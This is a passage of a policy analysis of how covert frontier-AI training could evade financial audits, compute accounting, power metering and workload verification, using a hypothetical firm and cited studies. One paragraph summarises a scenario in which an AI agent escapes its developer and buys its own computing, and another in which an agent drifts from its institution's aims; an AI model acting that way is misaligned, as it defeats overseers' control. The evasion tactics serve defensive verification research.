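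High-Flyer's second cluster eventually had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. It had 5,000 in 2022 according to one account, so the fund may have built it in stages. The purchase was lawful because the United States did not restrict sales of A100s to China until the second half of 2022. High-Flyer presented its clusters as a platform for AI research as well as trading, and said outside scientists used about a quarter of the computing in 2022.

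In April 2023, High-Flyer announced that it would set up a separate organisation to pursue artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. It registered DeepSeek as a company that July. DeepSeek released its first language models in November 2023 and DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

A bank reviewing the 2021 purchase would have found a successful fund that relied on deep learning for its trading and was spending its own money on machines for deep learning. That explanation was reasonable and, as far as anyone knows, true. To challenge it, an analyst would have needed to know how much computing a trading fund can use. Liang said in a 2023 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that quantitative investing alone needs very few chips. Others in his trade might have guessed from the size of the order that it was more than trading required.

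High-Flyer's A100s could have trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. They cannot use the 8-bit numbers that double the speed of newer chips, but 10,000 of them running at half their rated speed would take a little over three weeks to perform the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that V3 needed, and about 74 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. If a ban had been in force in 2023, High-Flyer could have broken it without making another large payment.

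DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for China after the US restrictions. It has since said that it used A100s in preparatory experiments for R1, a later model. High-Flyer's case shows that an early chip purchase can give a company a research team and the means to begin, even if its best-known training run uses later hardware. An investigator who followed payments in 2023 would have had a second chance to notice the AI work, though by then DeepSeek was openly an AI company.

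The example was also chosen with hindsight. Trading firms in several countries own large clusters, and most have not founded AI laboratories. High-Flyer's case shows that the change of use can happen, but not how often it does.

### Developers that already have the chips

A company that rents out computing does not have to explain buying chips. It may have bought them years before a ban, and its bank expects it to buy more. A cloud provider with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours. It would lose $8.4 million in rent, the same amount a customer would pay for the run, and that loss could be mistaken for unsold hours and maintenance.

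Data-centre owners and cryptocurrency miners are harder to classify. A data-centre landlord may own the building and power supply while its tenants own the chips, so it would need a tenant's help to train AI. Bitcoin miners own specialised machines that cannot train AI, but they have large power connections, and several have begun hosting AI chips. Miners of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, used graphics chips until Ethereum mining ended in 2022. CoreWeave, the company that borrowed against its chips, started as an Ethereum miner.

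Few financial checks apply to such operators. A lender might monitor their income, and a bank might ask about a large unexplained customer. A customer who notices missing capacity or an employee who sees the job running is more likely to expose them. Scher suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as a covert project and try to rent chips. These would catch operators willing to sell computing to a stranger, but not those training a model for themselves.

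A licensed AI developer has even less to explain. A company licensed to train models up to 10²⁴ FLOP could train one to 10²⁵ with the same chips, engineers and electricity contract. It has paid for all of them openly, and its licence accounts for the payments. It needs no cover story because the bank and the regulator already know that it trains AI models, so it only has to hide the size of a particular run.

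Financial checks would help only if the developer bought or rented more computing than it had declared. Otherwise, detection would depend on the company's employees, inspectors, or a new model that performs better than its declared training can explain. Scher lists the last of these but warns that researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities well enough to treat an unexpected gain as proof.

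### States that train through a national company

A government could place a secret project inside a telecommunications company, a cloud provider or a defence contractor that it controls. It would have to hide the project's purpose, and perhaps its own role, from other countries, but not from its own banks, because the financial intelligence unit that receives their reports works for the government that is breaking the agreement. The unit's analysts might never hear of the project, or they might be told to ignore it. Foreign units can ask them for information but cannot compel an answer.

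Governments have hidden far more than Ostrey's $312.5 million. The United States spent about $2 billion building the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and most members of Congress who approved the money did not know what it was for.

Payments that cross a border provide more evidence. If a national company imports chips, the seller's government can see the sale, and foreign intelligence agencies may be able to follow the money through banks abroad. A country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, can avoid this. Foreign spies, defectors and satellite images of new data centres are more likely than a bank to reveal the project. If the state buys through a front company overseas, ownership checks apply again, and the purchase becomes the easiest part of the project to detect.

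### Groups below the size limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a group keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered. With that many, the group would cross the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week and reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training of older models, in 73 days. A group of academics or hobbyists could therefore break the agreement with equipment they owned legally and did not have to declare.

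A bank would learn almost nothing from the payments. Those chips cost roughly $500,000, and universities, hospitals and engineering firms often spend that much on computers. Renting enough chips for a run of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $84,000, and the group could split the spending among several providers.

Secret research needs even less hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to produce about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all, although he did not study the question in detail. He expects groups using them to progress slowly. He thinks some might publish their results for ideological reasons, which may be the most likely way for them to be exposed.

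### How others sort the suspects

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state with strong security and possibly secret data centres, whose project other countries may not know about. The second is an established, generally law-abiding AI organisation, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The third is a rogue academic or researcher with few resources. These match the state project, the licensed developer and the small group described here. Financial checks are weak against all three, except when the state has to buy abroad.

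His list leaves out wealthy outsiders such as Ostrey, which is understandable in a paper about restricting research, where expertise matters more than money. But the omission matters because the closest monitoring he describes, including resident auditors and software on employees' computers, applies to organisations that regulators already consider high-risk. An AI company would count as high-risk because its lawful work resembles the forbidden work, while a logistics software company probably would not. High-Flyer in 2021 would have been a borderline case, since it had the chips and some of the skills but worked in finance.

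Scher lists financial intelligence among the tools for watching known high-risk targets, where it might detect chip rentals or hiring, but he does not mention it in his account of the search for unknown ones. Hiring distinguishes a training project from ordinary computing better than a server order does. But Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert developer would then need fewer engineers, and its payroll would reveal less.

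*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system as a threat whose financial flows are "legitimate institutional expenditure". The phrase seems to fit Ostrey exactly, but in the paper's scenario nobody is secretly training a model or lying to a bank. An institution such as a defence ministry deploys an AI agent, a program that can plan and act with little supervision, to manage its supplies, and the agent gradually starts to make decisions that nobody intended. The ministry pays the bills and may not realise that anything is wrong.

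Bollinger and colleagues describe an AI agent that escapes its developer and has to obtain its own computing. They think financial intelligence could help detect it through unusual cloud bills, purchases of computing and cryptocurrency payments. Like a front company or a criminal group, the escaped agent would have to hide who was buying and where the money came from. An authorised agent inside a ministry, like a licensed developer, needs no new money. The paper's distinction between the two agents is therefore roughly the same as the one between front companies and licensed developers, but it rests on 14 interviews and a literature review, and there is no confirmed incident to test it against.

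For the ministry, Bollinger and colleagues recommend studying procurement records, budgets, contracts and staff changes for signs that the institution is drifting from its stated aims. Much of that material is public for a government body. Ostrey's equivalent records are mostly private, and an investigator would need to know what its declared use should cost to learn anything from them.

| Covert developer | What it must hide | Financial checks that apply | Likeliest point of exposure | What remains uncovered |
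|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front company for a barred party | Owner, often also purpose | Ownership, source of funds, sanctions | Payments that contradict export papers | Established intermediaries with their own funds |
| Criminal group | Origin of money, purpose | Full AML checks | Laundering, or the original crime | Small rentals with laundered money; stolen computing |
| Wealthy individual | Purpose | Source of wealth, ownership, business purpose | Hiring of known researchers | Money paid to an existing laboratory |
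| Cash-rich company outside AI | Purpose | Usual pattern, reasonable explanation | An insider, or a specialist who doubts the need | Almost any purchase with a plausible use |
| Cloud, data-centre or mining operator | Purpose | Lender's and bank's routine checks | Staff or customers | Use of chips it already owns |
| Licensed AI developer | Size of a training run | Comparison of spending with its declaration | Staff, inspectors or an unexpectedly capable model | Runs on declared chips |
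| State project in a national company | Purpose, sometimes the state's role | Foreign checks on payments abroad | Foreign intelligence or imported chips | Domestic chips and domestic money |
| Small group below the size limits | Purpose | Routine checks, with nothing unusual to find | Its own publications or members | Nearly everything it buys or rents |

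## Comparing a company's chips, power and accounts with its declared use

AML monitoring searches millions of payments for unusual ones. An auditor can use the same records to check one named company. For Ostrey, the auditor would count its chips, work out how much computing they could have done in a year, and subtract the computing its declared work needed. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, Ostrey cannot have carried one out. If it is large enough, Ostrey would need to account for it.

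Scher and Thiergart propose a version of this, called compute accounting, for data centres under an international agreement. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets inspectors check the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are left unaccounted for to allow a violation. Ostrey's cluster has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2.8 million of them, so a counting error of just over 3 percent could hide such a run.

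### Locating the chips

The auditor can locate chips from sellers' records or from an official register like the one in the draft treaty. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a register of chip locations, and five include reports on how owners use their computing, which would give the auditor a declaration to test.

No register covers the world's chips today, so researchers estimate who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 percent, can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, who appear in the data as a single group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted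 for.

The figures come from a database run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. The tally almost certainly counts computing capacity rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit in which one newer chip can count as two or more.

"Traced" also overstates the evidence, since nobody followed these chips from the factory to a building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers estimate Nvidia's total chip sales from its revenue and average prices. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue, and the researchers divide that half among them using analysts' estimates. They then check the result against each company's capital spending, although none of these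 customers reports how much of that spending goes on AI chips.

This works reasonably well for very large owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But Ostrey's cluster is about 0.05 percent of the total. It would be counted under other owners, which, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, include small cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories, and businesses that buy their own chips for greater control or data privacy.

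Outside estimates of computing capacity don't cover Ostrey, and they would be too rough to audit it if they did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a 90 percent range of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for the capacity Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025. The width of that range is about 150 times the size of Ostrey's cluster.

The tally is also out of date. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's stock to grow about as fast that year as in 2025, when it tripled. Epoch AI's *Josh You*, a page listing one researcher's work, has later figures. It reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, and that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. These rates imply a stock of 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. If the same share of the stock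 still had no identified owner, that share would amount to 11 to 13 million instead of 4.5 million.

An auditor who already knows which company to check can do much better. Ostrey's server maker can supply the serial numbers, and someone can go to the building and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to check that the chips then stay there. Inspectors could install cameras, or they could verify each chip's location by timing its responses to servers around the world. The second method relies on a secret key inside the chip, and an owner who extracted the key could fake the location.

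The auditor would also have to ask what Ostrey rents. Epoch AI counts a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic are listed as owning very few, although each uses more than a million H100-equivalents. A register of owners would show no chips for a company that rents everything.

### Checking the site

If a company concealed its chips, investigators would have to find the building that holds them, which is harder than finding the owner. Open-source researchers have matched only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips to particular sites.

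Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that distinguishes data centres from other buildings in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample seems to have contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that gap.

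Cooling equipment is an independent reason to expect a limit in this range. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have a cooling tower. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

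Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single open analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but not how small a site a better program or an intelligence agency could find. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Better chips will also let larger clusters fit under the 10-megawatt line. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its electrical capacity grew a little over ninefold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Computing per megawatt therefore nearly doubled in two years. If that continues, clusters well above 10,000 H100-equivalents will fit under the line.

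Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, and a utility would notice a constant 10-megawatt load. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also run around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. A company could also avoid the utility by generating its own power.

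Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that hidden data centers are less likely to be underwater than underground or in buildings disguised as ordinary industry, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

Nobody needs to search for Ostrey's site, because its address is on the delivery note, the lease and any register. A satellite image would only confirm that the building exists. The auditor can still check whether the site's size fits the declaration. A company that declared 10,000 H100-equivalents but had a 30-megawatt grid connection and cooling to match would have to explain the extra capacity. Ostrey would pass this check because it has the number of chips it declares.

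### Working out what the chips could have done

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

possible FLOP = number of chips × rated speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that chips reach in practice. The 12-day figure for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP assumes 50% utilisation, as Scher and colleagues do, so each of Ostrey's 10,000 chips works at half the H100's rated 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need about 116 days for the same run. The whole cluster could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough for 31 such runs.

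Half the rated speed may be optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, assume that training reaches 15 to 35 percent of a chip's 16-bit speed, which is half its 8-bit speed. Their figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, so an H100 should do somewhat better. At 15 to 35 percent, Ostrey's cluster would need 33 to 78 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 1,000 chips would need 11 months to a little over two years.

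To clear a company, the auditor has to assume the fastest speed a skilled team could plausibly reach. Otherwise, a good team could train a model in fewer hours than the auditor calculated it would need. The slower speeds are probably more realistic for estimating how much a real offender would have to hide. The table shows how much of a year Ostrey would need for runs of different sizes.

| Size of run | Share of a year's chip-hours, at half the 8-bit speed | Share at Denain and Wu's speeds |
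|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.3 percent | 1 to 2 percent |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 percent | 9 to 21 percent |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32 percent | 92 percent to more than a year |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | More than three years | More than nine years |

Compute accounting is therefore strong evidence when the limit is high relative to the cluster's size. Two proposed AI agreements would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Under such a rule, the auditor could clear Ostrey for the year by counting its chips, without looking at its declared work. With a limit of 10²⁶, Ostrey would have to explain away at least four months of the whole cluster's time to hide a banned run, which would be difficult if it also had customers to serve. At 10²⁵, the missing share could be as small as ordinary record-keeping errors, and at 10²⁴ it almost certainly would be.

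The calculation has to cover every chip a company controls. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run. If a company had four such sites and could not account for 2 percent of a year's chip-hours at each, no single site would have enough unexplained chip-hours for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Together they would have 3.5 million, which is more than enough, although training across distant sites wastes some capacity.

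### What the accounts can show

To subtract the declared work, the auditor needs evidence of how heavily the chips were used and for whom. The company's books provide some of this evidence.

The balance sheet lists fixed assets, the buildings and equipment that a company keeps for years. The published version usually combines servers with everything else, but the company's internal asset ledger gives each server's cost and purchase date, and often its location. The auditor can use the ledger to check that Ostrey has declared every machine it paid for.

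Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over its working life, starting when the machine is ready for use. The start date matters more than the amount, because chips take time to install and a company can exaggerate the delay. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. Ostrey could therefore claim that its servers started work a month later than they did without looking suspicious. The false date would hide 7.3 million chip-hours, enough for more than two training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the ledger shows depreciation starting a month before the date Ostrey gave the regulator, an auditor can see that the two records conflict.

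The electricity bill puts an upper limit on the total work the chips can have done, since idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. At full power, Ostrey's cluster would use about 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, or about 2,900 in twelve days. The bill is good evidence against a company that claims its chips were idle when they were training a model. If the training replaced permitted work, however, the bill would barely change.

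Payroll records show how many engineers a company employs and sometimes which projects they work on. A logistics company with three people maintaining its AI service and seventeen on an unnamed project would invite questions. But Ostrey's engineers could spend most of the year on the service and a few weeks on the forbidden run without changing job titles.

Revenue per chip is most useful for companies that sell computing by the hour. At $3 per chip-hour, a cloud provider with 10,000 chips could earn at most about $263 million a year. If it reported $200 million, it would have sold about 67 million hours and left 21 million unsold, enough for seven runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Cloud providers normally have unsold hours, so this alone would not be suspicious. Ostrey's customers pay for software features, and their invoices don't show how many chip-hours they used.

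If a company rents its chips, the auditor can estimate how much computing it bought by dividing the cloud bill by the price per chip-hour and multiplying by the chip's speed in use. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price and speed. Denain and Wu use prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour along with their range of speeds. On those figures, a bill of $8.4 million, the assumed price of one run of 10²⁵ FLOP, would buy between 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An auditor with the contract would know the price, the type of chip and the number of hours, and would have to estimate only the speed.

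A count of a company's chips has to include both rented and owned ones, but published figures may cover only one kind. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, disclosed what it paid outside providers for research computing. Denain and Wu point out that this figure leaves out the cost of hardware Z.ai owns.

Ordinary financial auditors would not find the run, because they assess only whether the accounts are free of errors large enough to mislead investors. A common rule of thumb sets that threshold at 5 percent of pre-tax profit. If Ostrey made a pre-tax profit of $300 million on its $3 billion of sales, the threshold would be $15 million. Twelve days of the cluster's time costs about $2 million in depreciation, if Ostrey writes the servers off over five years, and about $0.2 million in electricity.

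Auditors also test whether assets exist by matching invoices to payments, inspecting a sample of the servers and writing to customers to confirm what they owe. Ostrey would pass these tests as easily as it passed its bank's checks, because a company can break a limit on training without misstating anything in its accounts.

A regulator could commission a different kind of audit, in which accountants carry out specific tests and report the results without giving a general opinion. Accountants already do this for clients. The tests could cover chip-hours instead of dollars, with a much smaller margin for error. The auditor would then depend less on Ostrey's own books and more on outside records, such as the utility's meter readings and the server maker's serial numbers.

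### Where the missing hours can go

Suppose Ostrey gives such an auditor the following declaration for one year. The figures are invented. The last column shows how much of each entry would have to be false to hide a run of 2.8 million chip-hours in it.

| Declared use | Million chip-hours | Evidence outside Ostrey | False share that hides the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI models for customers | 52.0 | Customers' contracts and records of use | 5 percent |
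| Internal research and testing | 9.0 | Almost none | 31 percent |
| Idle | 22.0 | Electricity meter | 13 percent |
| Faults and maintenance | 4.6 | Suppliers' repair records | 61 percent |
| Total | 87.6 | | 3 percent |

Ostrey could add a little to each entry instead of choosing one. It could set aside 1,000 of its chips for 116 days without its customers noticing. If it kept this tenth of the cluster working for the whole year, it would get 8.8 million chip-hours, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at the faster of Denain and Wu's speeds.

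Idle time and faults are believable explanations because large clusters often break down. Teague and colleagues note that during the 54 days Meta spent training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Meta reported that it still trained effectively more than 90 percent of the time. A company that lost a tenth of its hours to faults would be doing only slightly worse than one of the world's most experienced operators, which would not surprise an auditor.

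Electricity records make it riskier for a company to claim falsely that its chips were idle, though less so if it does the work on fewer chips for longer. If Ostrey's chips were normally busy 75 percent of the time and it ran all of them flat out for twelve days, average activity that month would rise to 85 percent, which monthly bills might reveal. If it instead ran 1,000 chips flat out for 116 days, activity across the cluster would rise by only 2.5 percentage points. A warm summer could have a similar effect on the bill, because cooling would use more power.

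A licensed AI developer could hide a run in its research budget far more easily than Ostrey could. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest went on work such as experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Outsiders can't tell a forbidden run from this other work by its cost, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costing $8.4 million would be about 6 percent of MiniMax's spending on research computing and less than 0.2 percent of OpenAI's.

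Denain and Wu's method also shows why public accounts cannot settle whether a company has trained a secret model. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they went public, but not how they divided it. Denain and Wu estimated the training share from the models each company had released, so they would have counted spending on a secret model as research. Their estimates are imprecise even for released models. They put the cost of training MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 at between $5 million and $51 million, and the difference between those figures is more than five times the cost of the forbidden run.

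Ostrey's largest entry is its work for customers, and 5 percent is a small exaggeration. The auditor could ask the retailers how many requests they sent to Ostrey's service, and Ostrey could not easily influence their answers. But the auditor would also need to know how much computing each request takes, and only Ostrey can supply that figure. If its engineers made the software 10 percent more efficient in March and did not mention it, the same customers would need about 47 million chip-hours over a full year instead of 52 million, and the retailers' records would still agree with Ostrey's. To test the declared 52 million, the auditor would need evidence of what the chips ran.

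## Checking what the chips are used for

Ostrey's auditor could count its chips and confirm how many requests its retail customers sent, but only Ostrey knew how much computing each request took. Better evidence has to come from closer to the chips. A cloud company can see how customers use the machines they rent, instruments can measure the power a chip or building draws, and inspectors and employees can see the work itself.

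### What a cloud provider learns about its customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to check their customers much as banks do. A provider would verify the identity of anyone using more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who fit high-risk profiles drawn up by the government. At the time, US cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips, so Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over export controls, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller cannot recall a chip it has shipped.

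A provider learns more than a bank about what the chips are used for, because it runs the machines and bills by the chip-hour. If Ostrey rented chips for its forbidden training run instead of using its own cluster, its bank would see only a larger bill. The provider would see 10,000 linked chips run at full capacity for twelve days and then stop, whereas chip use by a service for retailers would probably rise and fall with shopping hours.

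Total computing use is a much weaker sign than this pattern. A company that runs AI models for customers on 2,000 chips all year uses 17.5 million chip-hours, about six times what a 10²⁵ FLOP training run needs. A reporting threshold based on totals would flag many businesses that train nothing. Like a bank, the provider would have to ask them what they were doing, but its engineers could check the answers against what the machines had done.

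Most of the data for such checks already exists, and a law could require providers to use it without asking customers' permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND model under which customer checks should be combined with methods that measure computing. The main gap is that the checks cover only rented chips, and Ostrey owns its cluster. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep similar records of their own computing, but each company would be reporting on itself.

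### Instruments that recognise training

Workload verification, or checking what computations chips have performed, took much of its present form from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Shavit proposed that chips log their activity so that inspectors could compare a sample of the logs with the developer's account of its training.

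*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sorts the later proposals into six layers. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. In 2025, the paper concluded that a state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress, but that the other three could give some assurance with little preparation. It considered projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so its conclusions may not apply to Ostrey's twelve days.

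The sensors rely on a physical difference between training and other work. To answer a customer's request, a chip only runs the model forwards. In training, it also works backwards to trace the error and then updates the parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update stands out most. Memory speed probably limits that step, which gives it a distinctive electrical pattern. The researchers clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their software could also classify work from models that were new to it.

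Chips also report their own power use and temperature, and Rahman and Tajdari used those readings to recognise training across nine types of chip. This is cheaper than fitting probes, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so an inspector cannot rely on them alone.

Both methods learn from labelled examples of training. Another approach is to record a chip doing its declared work and flag anything that looks different, so the inspector doesn't need to predict how an operator might disguise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

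That result depends on the reference recordings. If they leave out one of the declared tasks, the monitor can raise alarms almost constantly, so the inspector knows something is wrong. If they include hidden training, the monitor can miss later training. Kimpson also tested only one small model, with 168 million parameters, on the same chip he used for the reference recordings.

His monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of Ostrey's 10,000 chips had a monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, however. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would probably set off thousands of monitors at once.

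Putting one meter on the building's electricity supply would be much simpler. Chips that train a model together compute at the same time and then slow down to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) borrows a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow this rhythm even when its speed drifts. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The paper simulates eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only one could hide a large share of a run from the method. In small-scale experiments, that disguise required roughly two to three times as much computing to train an equally good model, and sometimes more.

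| Study | What it measures | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | Nine types of chip | 98 percent accuracy | Detects 43 percent |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | One H200 | 97 percent accuracy | Detects 48 to 88 percent, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current, compared with declared work | One H200 | Flags at least 99.9 percent of training samples | About the same |
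| Kimpson and colleagues | Power used by a whole building | Simulation only | Detects at least 96 percent within five minutes | Detects 87 percent within a day |

The day-long test in the last row can be compared with the financial signs discussed earlier. Suppose again that 2 of 2,000 buyers are covert, and that all 2,000 have declared that they only run finished models. In the simulation, the test was designed to wrongly flag about 0.1 percent of honest sites, which would be about 2 here. It would catch about 1.7 of the 2 covert buyers, even with the hardest disguise. A flagged buyer would have a 47 percent chance of being covert, compared with 2 percent for the invented financial sign with a likelihood ratio of 20. Inspectors could visit the four or so flagged sites in a week.

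The results would probably be worse in real buildings. The meter detects a regular rhythm, and some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of requests overnight, also has one. The simulation also assumed that the main training run accounted for 90 percent of the peak power the AI work could draw, so a run on a small part of a cluster might be harder to detect. Nobody has published a test on a working data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues say the one they plan needs equipment that is not currently available.

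The rhythm can indicate what kind of work the chips are doing, but total energy use is a poor measure of how much they have done, because the energy needed for a calculation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing a power reading could fail to rule out. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity, and they found a way to hide at least 41 percent. The strictest extra checks they considered, including re-running the declared work, reduced the worst case to 5.9 percent.

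If the same figures held for Ostrey's cluster, 5.9 percent of a year's capacity would be about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The strictest power audit could then rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁵. An inspector should therefore use the meter mainly to detect the regular pattern of power use that training produces.

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Ostrey has declared 52 million chip-hours of work for retailers. An inspector could test that figure by rerunning a random sample of the logged requests on other chips. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so the same calculation can give slightly different answers on different systems. Some auditors have therefore had to accept approximate matches, which leave a dishonest company some room to explain away discrepancies.

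*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an exact match is usually possible. When the chip model, software versions and other settings stayed the same, repeated runs gave identical results, except for a few compressed models that used a particular software routine. Each time the model runs, the company has to record one extra number, the count of requests the chips processed together. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduced the rounding of four Nvidia chips, so an inspector might not need the same hardware as the company.

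Ostrey would have to falsify 5 percent of its customer work to hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If 5 percent of its logged requests were invented and would fail the check, an inspector who re-ran 100 randomly chosen requests from the log would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one invented request. The rounding could also reveal an undeclared improvement in Ostrey's software, like the one in the earlier example that made its service 10 percent more efficient in March. If the new software added numbers in a different order, its results would no longer match those of the declared version. However, some software changes don't affect the rounding, so a match would not prove that the software was unchanged.

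Inspectors would need a different method to check a licensed AI developer's training. Two honest training runs with different random starting points produce different valid models, so an inspector has no single correct result to compare against (*SciCheck*, 2026). But if the developer saves the model at intervals and records the order of its training data, an inspector can repeat a few steps from one saved point and should get almost the same result. *OVIG* (2026) finds that repeating steps this way gives more direct evidence than testing the finished model, and that cryptographic proofs, the main alternative, still take a lot of computing at scale.

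Re-running samples of the declared work shows that the work happened, but the inspector still has to account for the remaining chip-hours. The samples may also contain customers' data or a developer's trade secrets, so someone has to run them on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard for rival states. A national regulator checking Ostrey would have an easier job, since the company already has to trust it with other confidential records.

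### Making large training runs impractical

A regulator could also make Ostrey's cluster much worse at training without reducing its ability to serve customers. Scher and Thiergart propose fast connections within small groups of chips, such as 128, and slow connections between groups. Answering customers in text moves very little data between groups, whereas ordinary training moves a great deal. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

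On its own, a group of 128 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Methods like DiLoCo make the limit less reliable because they let separate sites train together over slow connections, though training this way is less efficient. The limit would need to be stricter under the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because one group could reach that total in about three months. It also can't apply to clusters that a licensed developer needs for training.

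Some researchers would rather build the checks into the hardware, for example with a secure processor beside each AI chip that records the chip's activity. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a version for existing chips could be designed and tested in under two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated this approach as needing research before it could withstand determined tampering.

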